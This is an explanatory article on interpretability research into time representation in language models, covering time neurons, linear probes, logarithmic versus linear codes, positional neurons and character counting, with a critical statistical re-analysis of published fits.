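# Time neurons and logarithmic compression in language models

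## Background: language models, kinds of time and logarithmic codes

Time neurons are units inside a language model whose activity varies systematically with the date of whatever the text describes. Researchers have reported such units in several open models, along with patterns across many units that track dates or lengths of time. Several of these codes look logarithmic, meaning that the model's internal scale places remote years closer together than recent ones, and long durations closer together than short ones. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, reported this for calendar years, and Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, for durations from one day to five hundred years. Human perception compresses many quantities in roughly the same way, so this research borrows much of its vocabulary from psychology. Most of the experiments used open models released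 between 2023 and 2025, and the results may not apply to the frontier systems of late 2026.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It then produces a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, the system picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

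The computation runs through a stack of layers. For each token the model carries a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. The usual name for this running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, one layer does roughly this:

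h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads, of which each layer has many, bring in information from other positions in the text. They are what lets the word "then" pick up a year from two sentences earlier. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length:

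MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each number just after σ in this calculation is the activation of one neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word "neuron" only in this sense, and not for the entries of the residual stream. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is a meaningful unit in the calculation. Nothing acts separately on single entries of the residual stream, and one could rotate its axes without changing the computation, so researchers look for directions there instead. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one per entry, chosen in the hope that the weighted sum rises and falls with the quantity of interest.

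A neuron that responds to dates may also respond to many other things, a property called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A popular explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. This causes little trouble when the features rarely occur together. Text about medieval Florence seldom contains Python code, so a neuron that responds to both is seldom ambiguous in practice, though the two interfere somewhat when they do appear together.

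Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them to give every feature its own. Whatever its cause, polysemanticity limits what a single time neuron can show. A neuron that tracks years in one set of prompts may track something quite different in another. A model with no neuron that cleanly tracks dates could still encode them very well, as a direction spread over thousands of neurons.

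### Four quantities called time

A user might tell a language model that a bridge opened in 1890 and ask for a maintenance plan covering the next thirty years. This prompt contains a calendar date, 1890, and a duration, thirty years. Each token also has a position in the text: "1890" comes fifth or sixth, whatever it refers to. Wall-clock time is the real time that passes while the user types and while the computer produces the answer.

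A model can have a good code for one of these kinds of time and none for another. For example, a neuron that responds to "1890" may not respond to "for over a century". Gupta and Shenk separate durations from calendar dates because earlier work on years measured the distance between points in time rather than how long something lasts. They study the temporal horizon, meaning how far ahead an event or plan lies.

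Position and wall-clock time are easier to confuse, since both advance as a text goes on. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, state flatly that token position is not elapsed time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, explain why with two users. One thinks for a long while and types a short question; the other pastes in a long passage in a moment. The slow user supplies few tokens and the fast one many, and the token count gives no hint of how long either took. For the model's own output the count is a better guide, because a given machine produces tokens at a fairly steady rate:

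wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

But the prompt doesn't include the rate at which the model generates tokens. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a consumer one.

A model can still receive wall-clock time from outside. Siavoshian and colleagues built prompts in which the right action depended on how many seconds had passed, and fed this number into a small open model's activations through a separate channel. After training, the model chose correctly 93% of the time with the channel and 55% without it. More often, models get the time from text, such as timestamps. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked recent AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) how long their own runs had taken. When they removed the time cues from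 the record, the typical error grew 2.5-fold for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

A model may not behave suitably even when the prompt states a duration. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), Cheng and colleagues added the time since the last message to the prompt, but most models' decisions about using tools came no closer to human judgements. These failures are not evidence against an orderly internal code for centuries, and finding such a code would not be evidence that a model can tell how long it has been running.

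### Linear, logarithmic and power-law codes

A code, in this setting, is a rule that turns a quantity x, such as a number of days, into an internal value f(x), such as a neuron's activation or a place along a direction. The candidates are:

- linear: f(x) = a + b·x
- logarithmic: f(x) = a + b·log x
- power law: f(x) = k·xᵖ

In a linear code, equal differences take equal steps. In a logarithmic code, equal ratios do. Going from 10 to 20 doubles the quantity and so does going from 500 to 1,000, so on a logarithmic scale the two steps are the same size. Going from 500 to 510 adds ten, just as going from 10 to 20 does, but the ratio is only 1.02 and the step is 35 times smaller. With natural logarithms and the constants set to a = 0 and b = k = 1, the steps come out as follows:

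| Step | Linear | Power law, p = 0.5 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 500 to 510 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 500 | 9.26 | 0.69 |

The power law xᵖ lies between the linear and logarithmic forms. It is linear at p = 1, and as p approaches 0, its shifted and rescaled form (xᵖ − 1)/p approaches log x. The step from 500 to 1,000 is 50ᵖ times the step from 10 to 20, or fifty times at p = 1, about seven times at p = 0.5 and about one and a half times at p = 0.1. A small fitted exponent therefore suggests a curve close to a logarithm, though it may be impossible to tell the two apart in noisy data.

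The names of these rules come from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination* sets out two laws that people often confuse. Weber's law says that the smallest detectable increase in a stimulus S is a fixed fraction of it, ΔS = k·S. Fechner's law says that the perceived strength of the stimulus is proportional to log S. Fechner derived his law by assuming that every just-noticeable increase adds the same amount of sensation. Adding up steps of size ΔS/S then gives a logarithm. Together, the two are called the Weber-Fechner law. Stevens later asked people to put numbers on their sensations and found that a power law described the answers better, as *On the difficulty to think in ratios* recounts. The exponent p is named the Stevens exponent after him, and a value below 1 means compression.

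The case for a logarithmic scale depends on Fechner's assumption. *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, an analysis of decisions by rats, points out that errors growing in proportion to a quantity are equally compatible with a logarithmic scale with constant noise and a linear scale with noise that grows with the quantity. Behaviour that obeys Weber's law is therefore weak evidence for an internal logarithmic code. With a language model, we can also examine the activations, which should help distinguish the two possibilities.

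Calendar years need a modified formula. On a plain logarithmic scale the years from 2015 to 2024 would span 0.0045 and the years from 1525 to 1534 would span 0.0059, so the sixteenth century would get slightly more room than the present. That is the opposite of what people mean when they describe remote years as compressed. The variant that Li and colleagues use measures from a reference year R:

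f(x) = a + b·log|R − x|

If R is 2025, then 2015 is ten years away and 2024 is one year away, so they are log 10 − log 1, or 2.30, apart on the logarithmic scale. The years 1525 and 1534 are 500 and 491 years away, so they are 0.018 apart. Both pairs span nine years, but the recent nine take up about 127 times as much of the scale. The formula gives 2015 and 2035 the same value, so by itself it does not distinguish past from future. It is also undefined at R, because zero has no logarithm, so an analyst has to leave that year out or add a small constant to the distance.

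The range an experiment covers heavily affects how well it can distinguish the two rules. The years in that study run from 1525 to 2524, so x grows by a factor of only 1.66, and a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variance in log x. Plain logarithmic and linear codes for the year number would therefore be almost indistinguishable. Gupta and Shenk's horizons differ by a factor of about 180,000, and over that range the two rules make very different predictions.

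### The comparison with brains

The comparison with biology draws on findings about number and elapsed time. The idea of a logarithmic mental number line rests partly on experiments by Dehaene and colleagues with the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words. According to the summary in *Money counts*, participants placed Mundurucu numerals logarithmically along a line, while those with more schooling placed Portuguese numerals linearly. Critics reply that people may solve such tasks by proportional reasoning, without an internal logarithmic scale. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in humans, monkeys and birds that each respond most strongly to a particular number of dots, with broader tuning for larger numbers. For elapsed time, the closest parallel is the time cells of the hippocampus, a brain region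 important for memory. These cells fire one after another following an event, each at its own delay. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, analysed 131 such cells in four rats that had to remember an object through an eight-second delay. If the cells' delays are spaced logarithmically (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), each cell's firing window should widen in proportion to its delay, and the number of cells with delay t should fall off as 1/t. The recordings matched both predictions. Howard, in *Memory for time*, compares the result to looking back along a row of evenly spaced telephone poles, where the far ones appear closer together. The rats' cells track seconds since something happened to the animal, whereas the language-model studies mostly concern dates and durations in text, so the two are similar only in mathematical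 form.

### Probes, fits and interventions

A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier trained on a model's activations. To probe for years, one runs the model on prompts with known years, stores the residual stream at some layer, finds the weights that best predict the year, and tests them on other prompts. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain this information in an easily recoverable form. Later layers may still not use it, and the probe may rely on something correlated with the year instead. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels as a control. If it does about as well on those, its success with the real labels is little evidence that the activations encode the year.

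R² is the share of variance in one quantity that a formula or a probe accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the average. A high R² for a logarithmic formula is weak evidence on its own that the relationship is logarithmic, because one steadily rising curve often fits another quite well. Interpreting an R² of 0.95 therefore requires comparing it with the R² of rival formulas on the same data.

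An intervention changes a model's activations while it runs, to test whether the output changes. In activation patching, a researcher might run the model on a prompt about 1890, copy the part of the activations that seems to carry the date, and insert it while the model runs on a prompt about 1990. If the answer shifts from motorways towards steam trains, the model uses that part. Amnesic probing instead removes the direction that a probe has found and measures how much worse the model performs. A null result is hard to interpret, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A drop in performance can also mislead if the removal damages other information.

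Three questions recur in research on these codes. The first is whether the code is logarithmic or compressed in some other way that a logarithm happens to fit. The second is whether the model uses the code when it answers a question or makes a plan. The third is whether the code comes from the statistics of the training text, as one might expect from the efficient coding hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a limited system gives its finest resolution to the values it encounters most often.

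## Individual neurons that respond to dates

Researchers have mainly looked for time neurons by examining either their weights or their activity. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained a probe for dates and then searched for neurons whose weights pointed in the same direction as the probe. Li and colleagues gave models the same four digits, labelled once as a year and once as a plain number, and kept the neurons that were more active for the year. The two searches find rather different neurons, and only Li and colleagues describe what they found as a logarithmic code.

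### Neurons whose weights line up with a probe

The 2023 study used Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Gurnee and Tegmark fed the models three lists of names with known dates: 37,539 historical figures and their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books and their release dates, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. A prompt might be "Cleopatra" or "Stephen King's It". The prompts don't state the date, so any information about it has to come from the model's training. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the date from the residual stream at the last token of the name.

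A trained probe is a list of weights p, one for each entry of the residual stream. Each neuron comes with lists of the same length. Its input weights are a row of the matrix W₁, and they determine which weighted sum of the residual stream drives the neuron. Its output weights are a column of W₂, and they determine what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. One can compare either list with the probe by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

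cos(w, p) = (w · p) / (‖w‖ ‖p‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. A neuron whose input weights have a high cosine with p responds to nearly the same sum that the probe computes. If its output weights have a high cosine with p, the neuron moves the residual stream along the date direction.

The paper doesn't report the cosines or a cut-off, so it is hard to judge how unusual these neurons are. The smallest Llama-2 model has a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. The model has some 350,000 neurons, so the best match among them would reach about 0.07 or 0.08 by chance.

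Gurnee and Tegmark multiplied the stored residual streams by the weights of the best-aligned neurons and plotted the resulting sums against the true dates. The sums followed the dates for every type of entity in the lists. The best-documented example is neuron 3,610 in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, which has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. This neuron alone captures a good part of the date information that a probe recovers from the whole residual stream at about the same depth. The probe had an R² of 0.788 on new examples, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.89.

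We can split a neuron's weights into a part along p and a remainder at right angles to it. The part along p follows dates as well as the probe does, but the remainder may follow anything. At a cosine of 0.3, for example, the remainder is about three times as long as the part along p and could easily outweigh the date signal, though for this neuron it evidently doesn't.

Those plots don't show the neurons' actual activity, though, because the plotted sums leave out the nonlinearity. In Llama models, the activation is the product of two such sums, one of which first passes through the nonlinearity. A neuron's input can therefore rise smoothly from 1950 to 2020 while its activation stays near zero until 1990. For a neuron that matched on its output weights, the plot shows that its weights point along a date-related direction, but not whether the neuron is more active for some dates than for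 others.

Gurnee and Tegmark suggest treating the probe as a rough upper bound on how well the model represents dates, and the single neuron as a lower bound. They expect superposition to spread most features over many neurons, so they do not regard individual neurons as the right level of analysis. But they call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses its date information, because the neurons were trained only to predict the next token. I think that is too strong a claim to base on the alignment between a neuron's weights and the probe alone. The alignment is still some evidence, because the model was trained before the probe existed, so the neuron's weights were not trained to match it. Gurnee and Tegmark also changed the activity of a few neurons and observed the output, which is a more direct test of use.

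This work does not establish whether the code is logarithmic. The probe's target was the date on a linear scale, so the search favoured neurons that fit a linear scale. The correlations given with the plots are Spearman correlations, which depend only on the order of the values, so replacing every value with its logarithm would not change them.

### Neurons that prefer the label "Year"

Li and colleagues studied ten open models from two families, Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Their procedure for finding temporal-preferential neurons went as follows:

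1. For each value from 1525 to 2524, they gave the model the prompts "Year: x-x-x-x" and "Number: x-x-x-x", with the four digits in place of the x's. This made 1,000 matched pairs.
2. They recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron, in every layer, at the last token of the prompt.
3. For each neuron they computed Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of values are. It is the mean activation under "Year" minus the mean under "Number", divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets. They required d above 2.
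4. They ran a paired t-test on the 1,000 differences and required p below 0.0001, after a correction for testing so many neurons.
5. They required the neuron to be more active under "Year" for over 95% of the values.

Between 0.67% and 1.71% of a model's neurons passed the filter, mostly in the middle and late layers. The paper takes their position as a sign that time is a high-level, abstract feature. That may be right, but late layers also prepare the next token. The text after a year tends to differ from the text after a number, so neurons that help predict that text would also pass the filter.

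Li and colleagues averaged the activations of the 1,000 neurons with the largest d in each model, year by year. In several models the average is lowest at one year and rises towards both the past and the future. In the larger models, especially Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, this minimum lies near the present and the curve flattens with distance from it, roughly as a logarithm would.

They then fitted the reference-year formula, a + b·log|2025 − x|, to the activations of the temporal-preferential neurons in each layer, separately for past and future years.

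For each model, the paper shows the layer with the highest R². The best fit it highlights is for past years in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, with an R² of 0.756. The paper reports that all the models show the logarithmic pattern to some extent and that the fit generally improves with model size. The past and future sides of the trough differ in shape. The authors conclude that these neurons provide a neural basis for the Weber-Fechner law.

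### What the filter selects

The filter tests whether a neuron responds to the word "Year", not whether it responds differently to 1600 and 1900. A neuron that was equally active for all thousand years and silent for all thousand numbers would pass easily, though its activity would carry no information about which year was given.

In fact, Cohen's d works against neurons that distinguish between years. The standard deviation it divides by is the spread of a neuron's activations across the thousand values, so the more a neuron's activity varies with the year, the lower its d. Here are three imaginary neurons that are silent under "Number":

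| Response under "Year" | Mean | Spread across years | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 for every year | 1.00 | 0.05 | 28 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 with the logarithm of the distance from 2025 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 7.6 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 in proportion to the distance from 2025 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 2.45 |

The neuron whose activation doesn't depend on the date ranks first by a wide margin. The linear neuron, which separates remote years best, barely qualifies. A neuron that tracked the value perfectly, but equally under both labels, would have a d of 0 and be excluded.

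The order of the last two rows also matters for the question of shape. A logarithmic curve rises mostly within a few decades of 2025 and is nearly flat over the remaining centuries, so it varies less across the thousand years than a straight line with the same total rise, and gets a higher d. Taking the top 1,000 neurons by d therefore favours curves that are flat for most years and dip for a few, whatever the cause of the dip. It is unclear how much this affected the published averages, because real neurons also differ in their overall range and in how they respond to "Number", and these differences could matter more.

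The p-value requirement does nothing. If the paired values are independent, a d of 2 with 1,000 pairs gives

t = d · √(1000/2) = 2 × 22.4 ≈ 45

The values in a pair share their digits, so they probably rise and fall together, which makes t larger still. Even if they moved in exactly opposite directions, the worst case, t would be about 32. A p-value of 0.0001 requires a t of only about 4, and correcting for a few million tests would still leave the required t far below 32. The consistency rule does have some effect, since a neuron with a d of exactly 2, normally distributed activations and independent values within each pair would prefer "Year" about 92% of the time and fail.

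Very small p-values can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The thousand pairs use different digits but the same wording, and a neuron that responds to "Year:" at the start of a prompt might not respond to "in the spring of 1874". Gurnee and Tegmark instead used thousands of different names, with no dates in the text. The two studies used different models and neither ran the other's test, so they don't show whether a neuron that follows the release dates of songs also prefers the label "Year".

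Another complication is that the top 1,000 neurons make up a different share of those that passed the filter in each model. Qwen2.5-72B has about 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. At the reported rates, between 16,000 and 40,000 of them passed, so the top 1,000 are only about 2.5% to 6% of that group. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 neurons, of which roughly 900 to 2,200 would pass, so its top 1,000 include at least nearly half of them. This difference could explain some of the improvement with model size in the averaged curves. Taking the same percentage of neurons from every model would be a fairer comparison.

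The filter also does not establish that its neurons are specific to time. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the ten models above, that take part in ordinary addition and also in calculations with hours, months and weekdays. These neurons make up 0.2% of the layer, and someone who tested them only on calendar questions might well call them time neurons. The "Number" prompts are a sensible precaution because they should remove any neuron that treats years and other numbers alike, but they would not remove one that responds to the size of any number and is also somewhat more active after the word "Year".

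### Fitting a logarithm to a straight line

An R² of 0.756 sounds like decent support for a logarithmic code, until one works out what a straight line would get.

Suppose the response were perfectly linear, so that activation rose by the same amount for every year further into the past. The past years in the study, 1525 to 2024, lie at distances d = 1, 2, …, 500 from 2025. If we fit a + b·log d to this straight line, R² is the squared correlation between d and log d:

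R² = Cov(d, log d)² / (Var(d) · Var(log d))

With natural logarithms, the covariance is 123.5, the variance of d is 20,833 and the variance of log d is 0.951. This gives

R² = 123.5² / (20,833 × 0.951) ≈ 0.77

If the distances were spread evenly and continuously from zero, the answer would be exactly 3/4. The sum here is slightly higher because the nearest year is at distance 1.

So a neuron with no compression at all would score 0.77 on this test, slightly more than the best layer of Qwen2.5-72B. The same calculation for some other shapes gives:

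| True response to past years, without noise | R² of a logarithmic fit |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic in the distance | 1.00 |
| Straight line plus a single jump at the year 2000 | up to 0.91 |
| Square root of the distance | 0.90 |
| Straight line | 0.77 |
| One level up to 1999, another from 2000 | 0.47 |

Some rows include a jump because a neuron might well respond to the first two digits of a year changing from "19" to "20". Such a neuron wouldn't measure distance from the present, but a gentle slope combined with one jump of the right size resembles a logarithm fairly closely.

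Real activations are noisy, and noise lowers R². A logarithmic fit would have an R² of 0.756 if the response were logarithmic and noise made up 24% of the variance, or if the response were linear and noise made up just under 2%. Based on that value alone, a straight line fitted to the same data could have an R² anywhere from 0.28 to more than 0.99. The published value is therefore compatible with both a strongly compressed code and an uncompressed one, though it does show that activation changes broadly with distance into the past.

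The choice of layer makes the R² even weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers, and the figure shows layer 71 because its R² was the highest. Picking the best of 80 curves with different shapes will produce a fairly good logarithmic fit through selection alone. A better procedure would choose the layer using one set of years and report the fit on another, or report R² for every layer alongside the R² of a straight-line fit.

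The formula is undefined at the reference year and changes fastest next to it. The ten years from 2015 to 2024 are 2% of the past years but account for 30% of the variance in log d. Much of the difference between a logarithm and a straight line therefore depends on a few recent years and on having the right reference year.

Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 because letting it vary by model generally gave results they couldn't interpret. They attribute this to a year's representation mixing temporal, numerical and other properties. A fixed value also allows a fair comparison between models. But their estimates from the models' similarity ratings were 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. If 2010 is right for the Llama model, 2009 should be very close to the bottom of its trough, but the formula with 2025 puts it at a distance of 16.

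### What an average over neurons can hide

The published curves are averages over many neurons, and an average can be logarithmic even if no individual neuron's response is. For example, nine neurons could each act as a switch, the first turning on for any year at least 1 year from the present, the second for any year at least 2 years away, and so on for 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 years. Each doubling of the distance would turn on one more neuron, so the average activation would rise in equal steps that approximate a logarithm.

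A model with nine such switches would still have a logarithmic code, so this would not necessarily count against the paper. Time cells in rats have much the same arrangement, with their delays spaced logarithmically. However, a thousand neurons that each follow the logarithm would be a different mechanism, and we can't tell from the average which of the two is present.

It is also unclear whether the average matters to the model. Each neuron's activation multiplies that neuron's own output weights, and later layers receive the sum of the resulting vectors. If the output weights of the 1,000 neurons point in many different directions, later layers don't receive the neurons' average activation. Gurnee and Tegmark's cosine test would be useful here, because the averaged curve would be much more meaningful if the output weights shared a direction.

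Individual units can look nothing like a smooth trough. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) examined three small models using transcoders. A transcoder is a wider stand-in for a feed-forward layer. Researchers train it to reproduce the layer's output with only a few units active at a time, in the hope that each unit will have a single meaning. These units, called features, are not the model's own neurons.

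Govindan and colleagues traced which features influenced the answers to questions such as who won a competition in a given year, and examined the features active on the year itself. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 appeared for every year they tested, from 2020 to 2024. Automatic descriptions of these features include "four-digit numbers representing years" and "years starting with the number 20". Each year also had roughly 40 other features that appeared reliably for that particular year.

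Some of the year-specific features also responded when the text contained no date. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 for people, places and events characteristic of each year from 2015 to 2024, and measured the features' activity on these texts. Several features in Gemma 2 2B peaked over one or two years and were inactive on text not tied to any particular date. In Qwen3-4B, however, the features were most active on that untied text, and in LLaMA 3.2 1B the pattern was jagged.

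Li and colleagues' filter would treat these groups differently. Its comparison of "Year" with "Number" should find a feature that responds to any four-digit year, though such a feature gives little information about which year it is. A feature that responds only to 2020 out of 1,000 years would fail both the d threshold and the consistency rule. If a model represented dates mostly with units like that, the filter would miss them. The presence of such features in Gemma 2 2B doesn't show that Qwen2.5-72B has similar neurons, and the plots cover ten recent years rather than a thousand.

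### The case for the authors' reading

The trough seems to me better evidence than the R². Li and colleagues did not specify the present year when they averaged the top 1,000 neurons. Ranking neurons by d may favour curves with a dip, but it does not favour a dip near 2025 over one near 1700. If a neuron merely tracked the size of the number, there would also be no reason for its response to reverse near the present. The larger models of both families have a minimum there, which supports the idea of a reference year even if the sides of the trough are not logarithmic.

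The R² may also understate how orderly the code is. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, which in the Qwen models is a single digit. If some neurons respond to the digit itself, their activation will rise and fall every ten years, which no smooth curve can account for. A wrong reference year would also lower the fit. If the highest achievable R² is well below 1, a value of 0.756 could be close to the best that any simple formula could do, though the same limit would apply to a straight line.

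The paper's conclusion also rests on other evidence. The paper reports a reference year and compression in the models' similarity ratings, in probes of the residual stream and in separate embedding models, and it interprets the neuron results together with these. Someone already persuaded by that other evidence could reasonably see the curves as a plausible mechanism. The data support the statement in the discussion that the neurons' activation "shows a correlation with the logarithmic distance". This experiment cannot establish the stronger claim in the conclusion that the neurons have "an efficient logarithmical coding scheme".

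The trough could have simpler explanations. Recent years are more common in text than remote ones, so a neuron that responds to unusual years would be least active near the present. Neurons that respond to the label might also be more active where the label adds more information. Most readers would recognize "2019" as a year without the label, but they would need it for "2387". Neither explanation requires a measure of distance in time. Plotting the same neurons under "Number" would help test the second explanation, because it would show how much of the curve depends on the digits and how much on their being labeled as a year.

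### Comparisons that would decide it

The easiest test, which needs no new runs of the model, is to fit other curves to the same activations, including at least a straight line, a power law with a free exponent, and a line with a jump at 2000. If the logarithm reached 0.756 in layer 71 and the straight line only 0.4, the case for compression would be good, but if the straight line reached 0.9, the claim for that layer would fail.

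Testing the curves on held-out years would be more demanding, provided the years are held out in blocks. Leaving out every other year would show little, since any smooth curve that fits 1801 and 1803 will also fit 1802. A better test would fit each curve on distances up to 100 years and use it to predict the longer ones. Suppose a logarithm and a straight line agree at 10 and 100 years, and call the rise between those points one unit. Between 100 and 500 years, the logarithm rises another 0.7 units and the straight line another 4.4, a difference that should be detectable even in noisy data.

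Fitting curves to each neuron separately would show whether the trough in the average comes from most of the neurons or from a few dozen with large activations. For each neuron that passed the filter, one could record which curve fits best, where its minimum lies and how much its activity depends on the year, then plot the results in a histogram. Ideally, the neurons would be chosen with a different filter that selects for variation across years.

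None of these comparisons is in the paper. The appendix to the 2025 version contains the prompts, the estimates of the reference year, and tables of fits for the similarity ratings and embeddings. Those tables compare the logarithm with other measures of distance, but only for the ratings and embeddings, not for the neurons. The version Li and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026 has the same filter and formula, and refers readers to the longer version for the full plots.

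Gupta and Shenk compared five formulas for how a direction in the residual stream varies with duration. They used the AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each adjustable parameter by two points, and they treated differences of less than six points as inconclusive. The logarithm beat a curve that used only the rank order of the durations by 2.6 to 4.8 points, which is inconclusive by that rule. Two curves with an extra bend beat the logarithm by 8 to 20 points in all seven models. Gupta and Shenk set these two aside as refinements of a logarithmic law that allow for flattening at very long durations, which is a defensible choice. But the logarithm was not the best description of the curve, even though its R² in those models averaged between 0.905 and 0.954, well above any value reported for the year neurons.

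## Position neurons and the sense of elapsed time

A neuron can track calendar dates without tracking elapsed time. Tracking elapsed time requires a signal that changes as time passes, and a transformer has very few. An hour's pause before a user's reply does not change the tokens unless the software adds a timestamp, so no neuron can detect it. The only running counts available are token position and whatever the model can work out from the tokens so far, such as the number of characters or sentences.

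### Neurons that follow token position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for positional neurons in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's nonlinearity turns every negative input into zero, so each neuron is either active or completely silent. The researchers ran texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. For each neuron they computed the mutual information between its being active and the position of the token:

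I = (1/T) · Σ [ f(p) · log(f(p)/f) + (1 − f(p)) · log((1 − f(p))/(1 − f)) ]

Here the sum runs over all T positions, f(p) is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the average of f(p) over all positions. A neuron that is equally active at every position gets zero. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second gets log 2, or about 0.69.

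Voita and colleagues kept neurons with a value above 0.05, which is a fairly low threshold. A neuron that is active on 34% of tokens in the first half and 66% in the second would just pass, though its activity would still depend mostly on the text. In the clearest cases, position determines whether a neuron is active, in encyclopedia articles and programs alike. Some of these neurons, which Voita and colleagues call oscillatory, are active over certain ranges of positions and inactive everywhere else. Others switch only once, from active to inactive or the reverse. In weaker cases, position only makes activity more or less likely.

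In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten oscillatory neurons together cover all the positions, with none redundant. Their active ranges have much the same shape but are shifted along the text. This arrangement resembles the time cells of the rat hippocampus, except that the rats' cells have wider firing windows at longer delays, while the ranges of these ten neurons do not widen systematically. The neurons therefore seem to encode position roughly linearly.

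Oscillatory neurons are the most common type of positional neuron in the models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position.

Positional neurons recur across training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models of two sizes, five of each, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They correlated the activity of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. Some of these were positional neurons, mostly in the first three layers. The researchers found their presence slightly puzzling, since GPT-2 already receives a learned vector for each position and could store the same information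 there.

### What newer position encodings change

OPT and GPT-2 add a position vector to the residual stream before the first layer, so a neuron's activation can depend directly on position. Llama, Qwen and most other recent open models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors inside each attention head by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, and the encoding does not directly add absolute position to the residual stream.

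Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with no position encoding, and it still developed strong positional neurons. Most were of the kind that switches once, and none was oscillatory. One possible mechanism relies on each token attending only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, the first token gets a share of 1/n, which a neuron could use to track position. This signal would be compressed even more steeply than a logarithm, since it changes by 0.009 between tokens 10 and 11 but by only 0.000001 between tokens 1,000 and 1,001. Other heads or later layers could correct for this loss of resolution.

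Results from OPT and GPT-2 therefore may not hold for newer models, which may also count something other than tokens. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave Qwen, Gemma and Llama models short lists of facts, such as who eats which food, and asked about one of them. The activations at the end of the question depended on whether that fact came first, second or third, not on its distance in tokens. Zhou averaged the difference in activations between questions about two positions in the list, then added this vector to the activations in a new context with different names. With four facts to choose from, Qwen switched to the intended one in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never caused the switch.

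The later positions in Zhou's lists are closer together in the activations than the early ones, and the first is the easiest to access. This is a kind of compression, but it favours the start of the list, whereas memory for elapsed time usually favours the most recent events. The lists also have too few positions to establish that the compression is logarithmic.

### Counting characters since the last line break

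The best-understood count in a language model is the number of characters in the current line, which resets at each line break. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings, a model needs an estimate of this count to predict the next line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

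After the second layer, a linear probe could read the character count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variance. In a dictionary of 10 million features, similar to those of a transcoder, ten features followed the count, each over its own range. In one prompt, the two active features covered about 35–55 and 45–65 characters.

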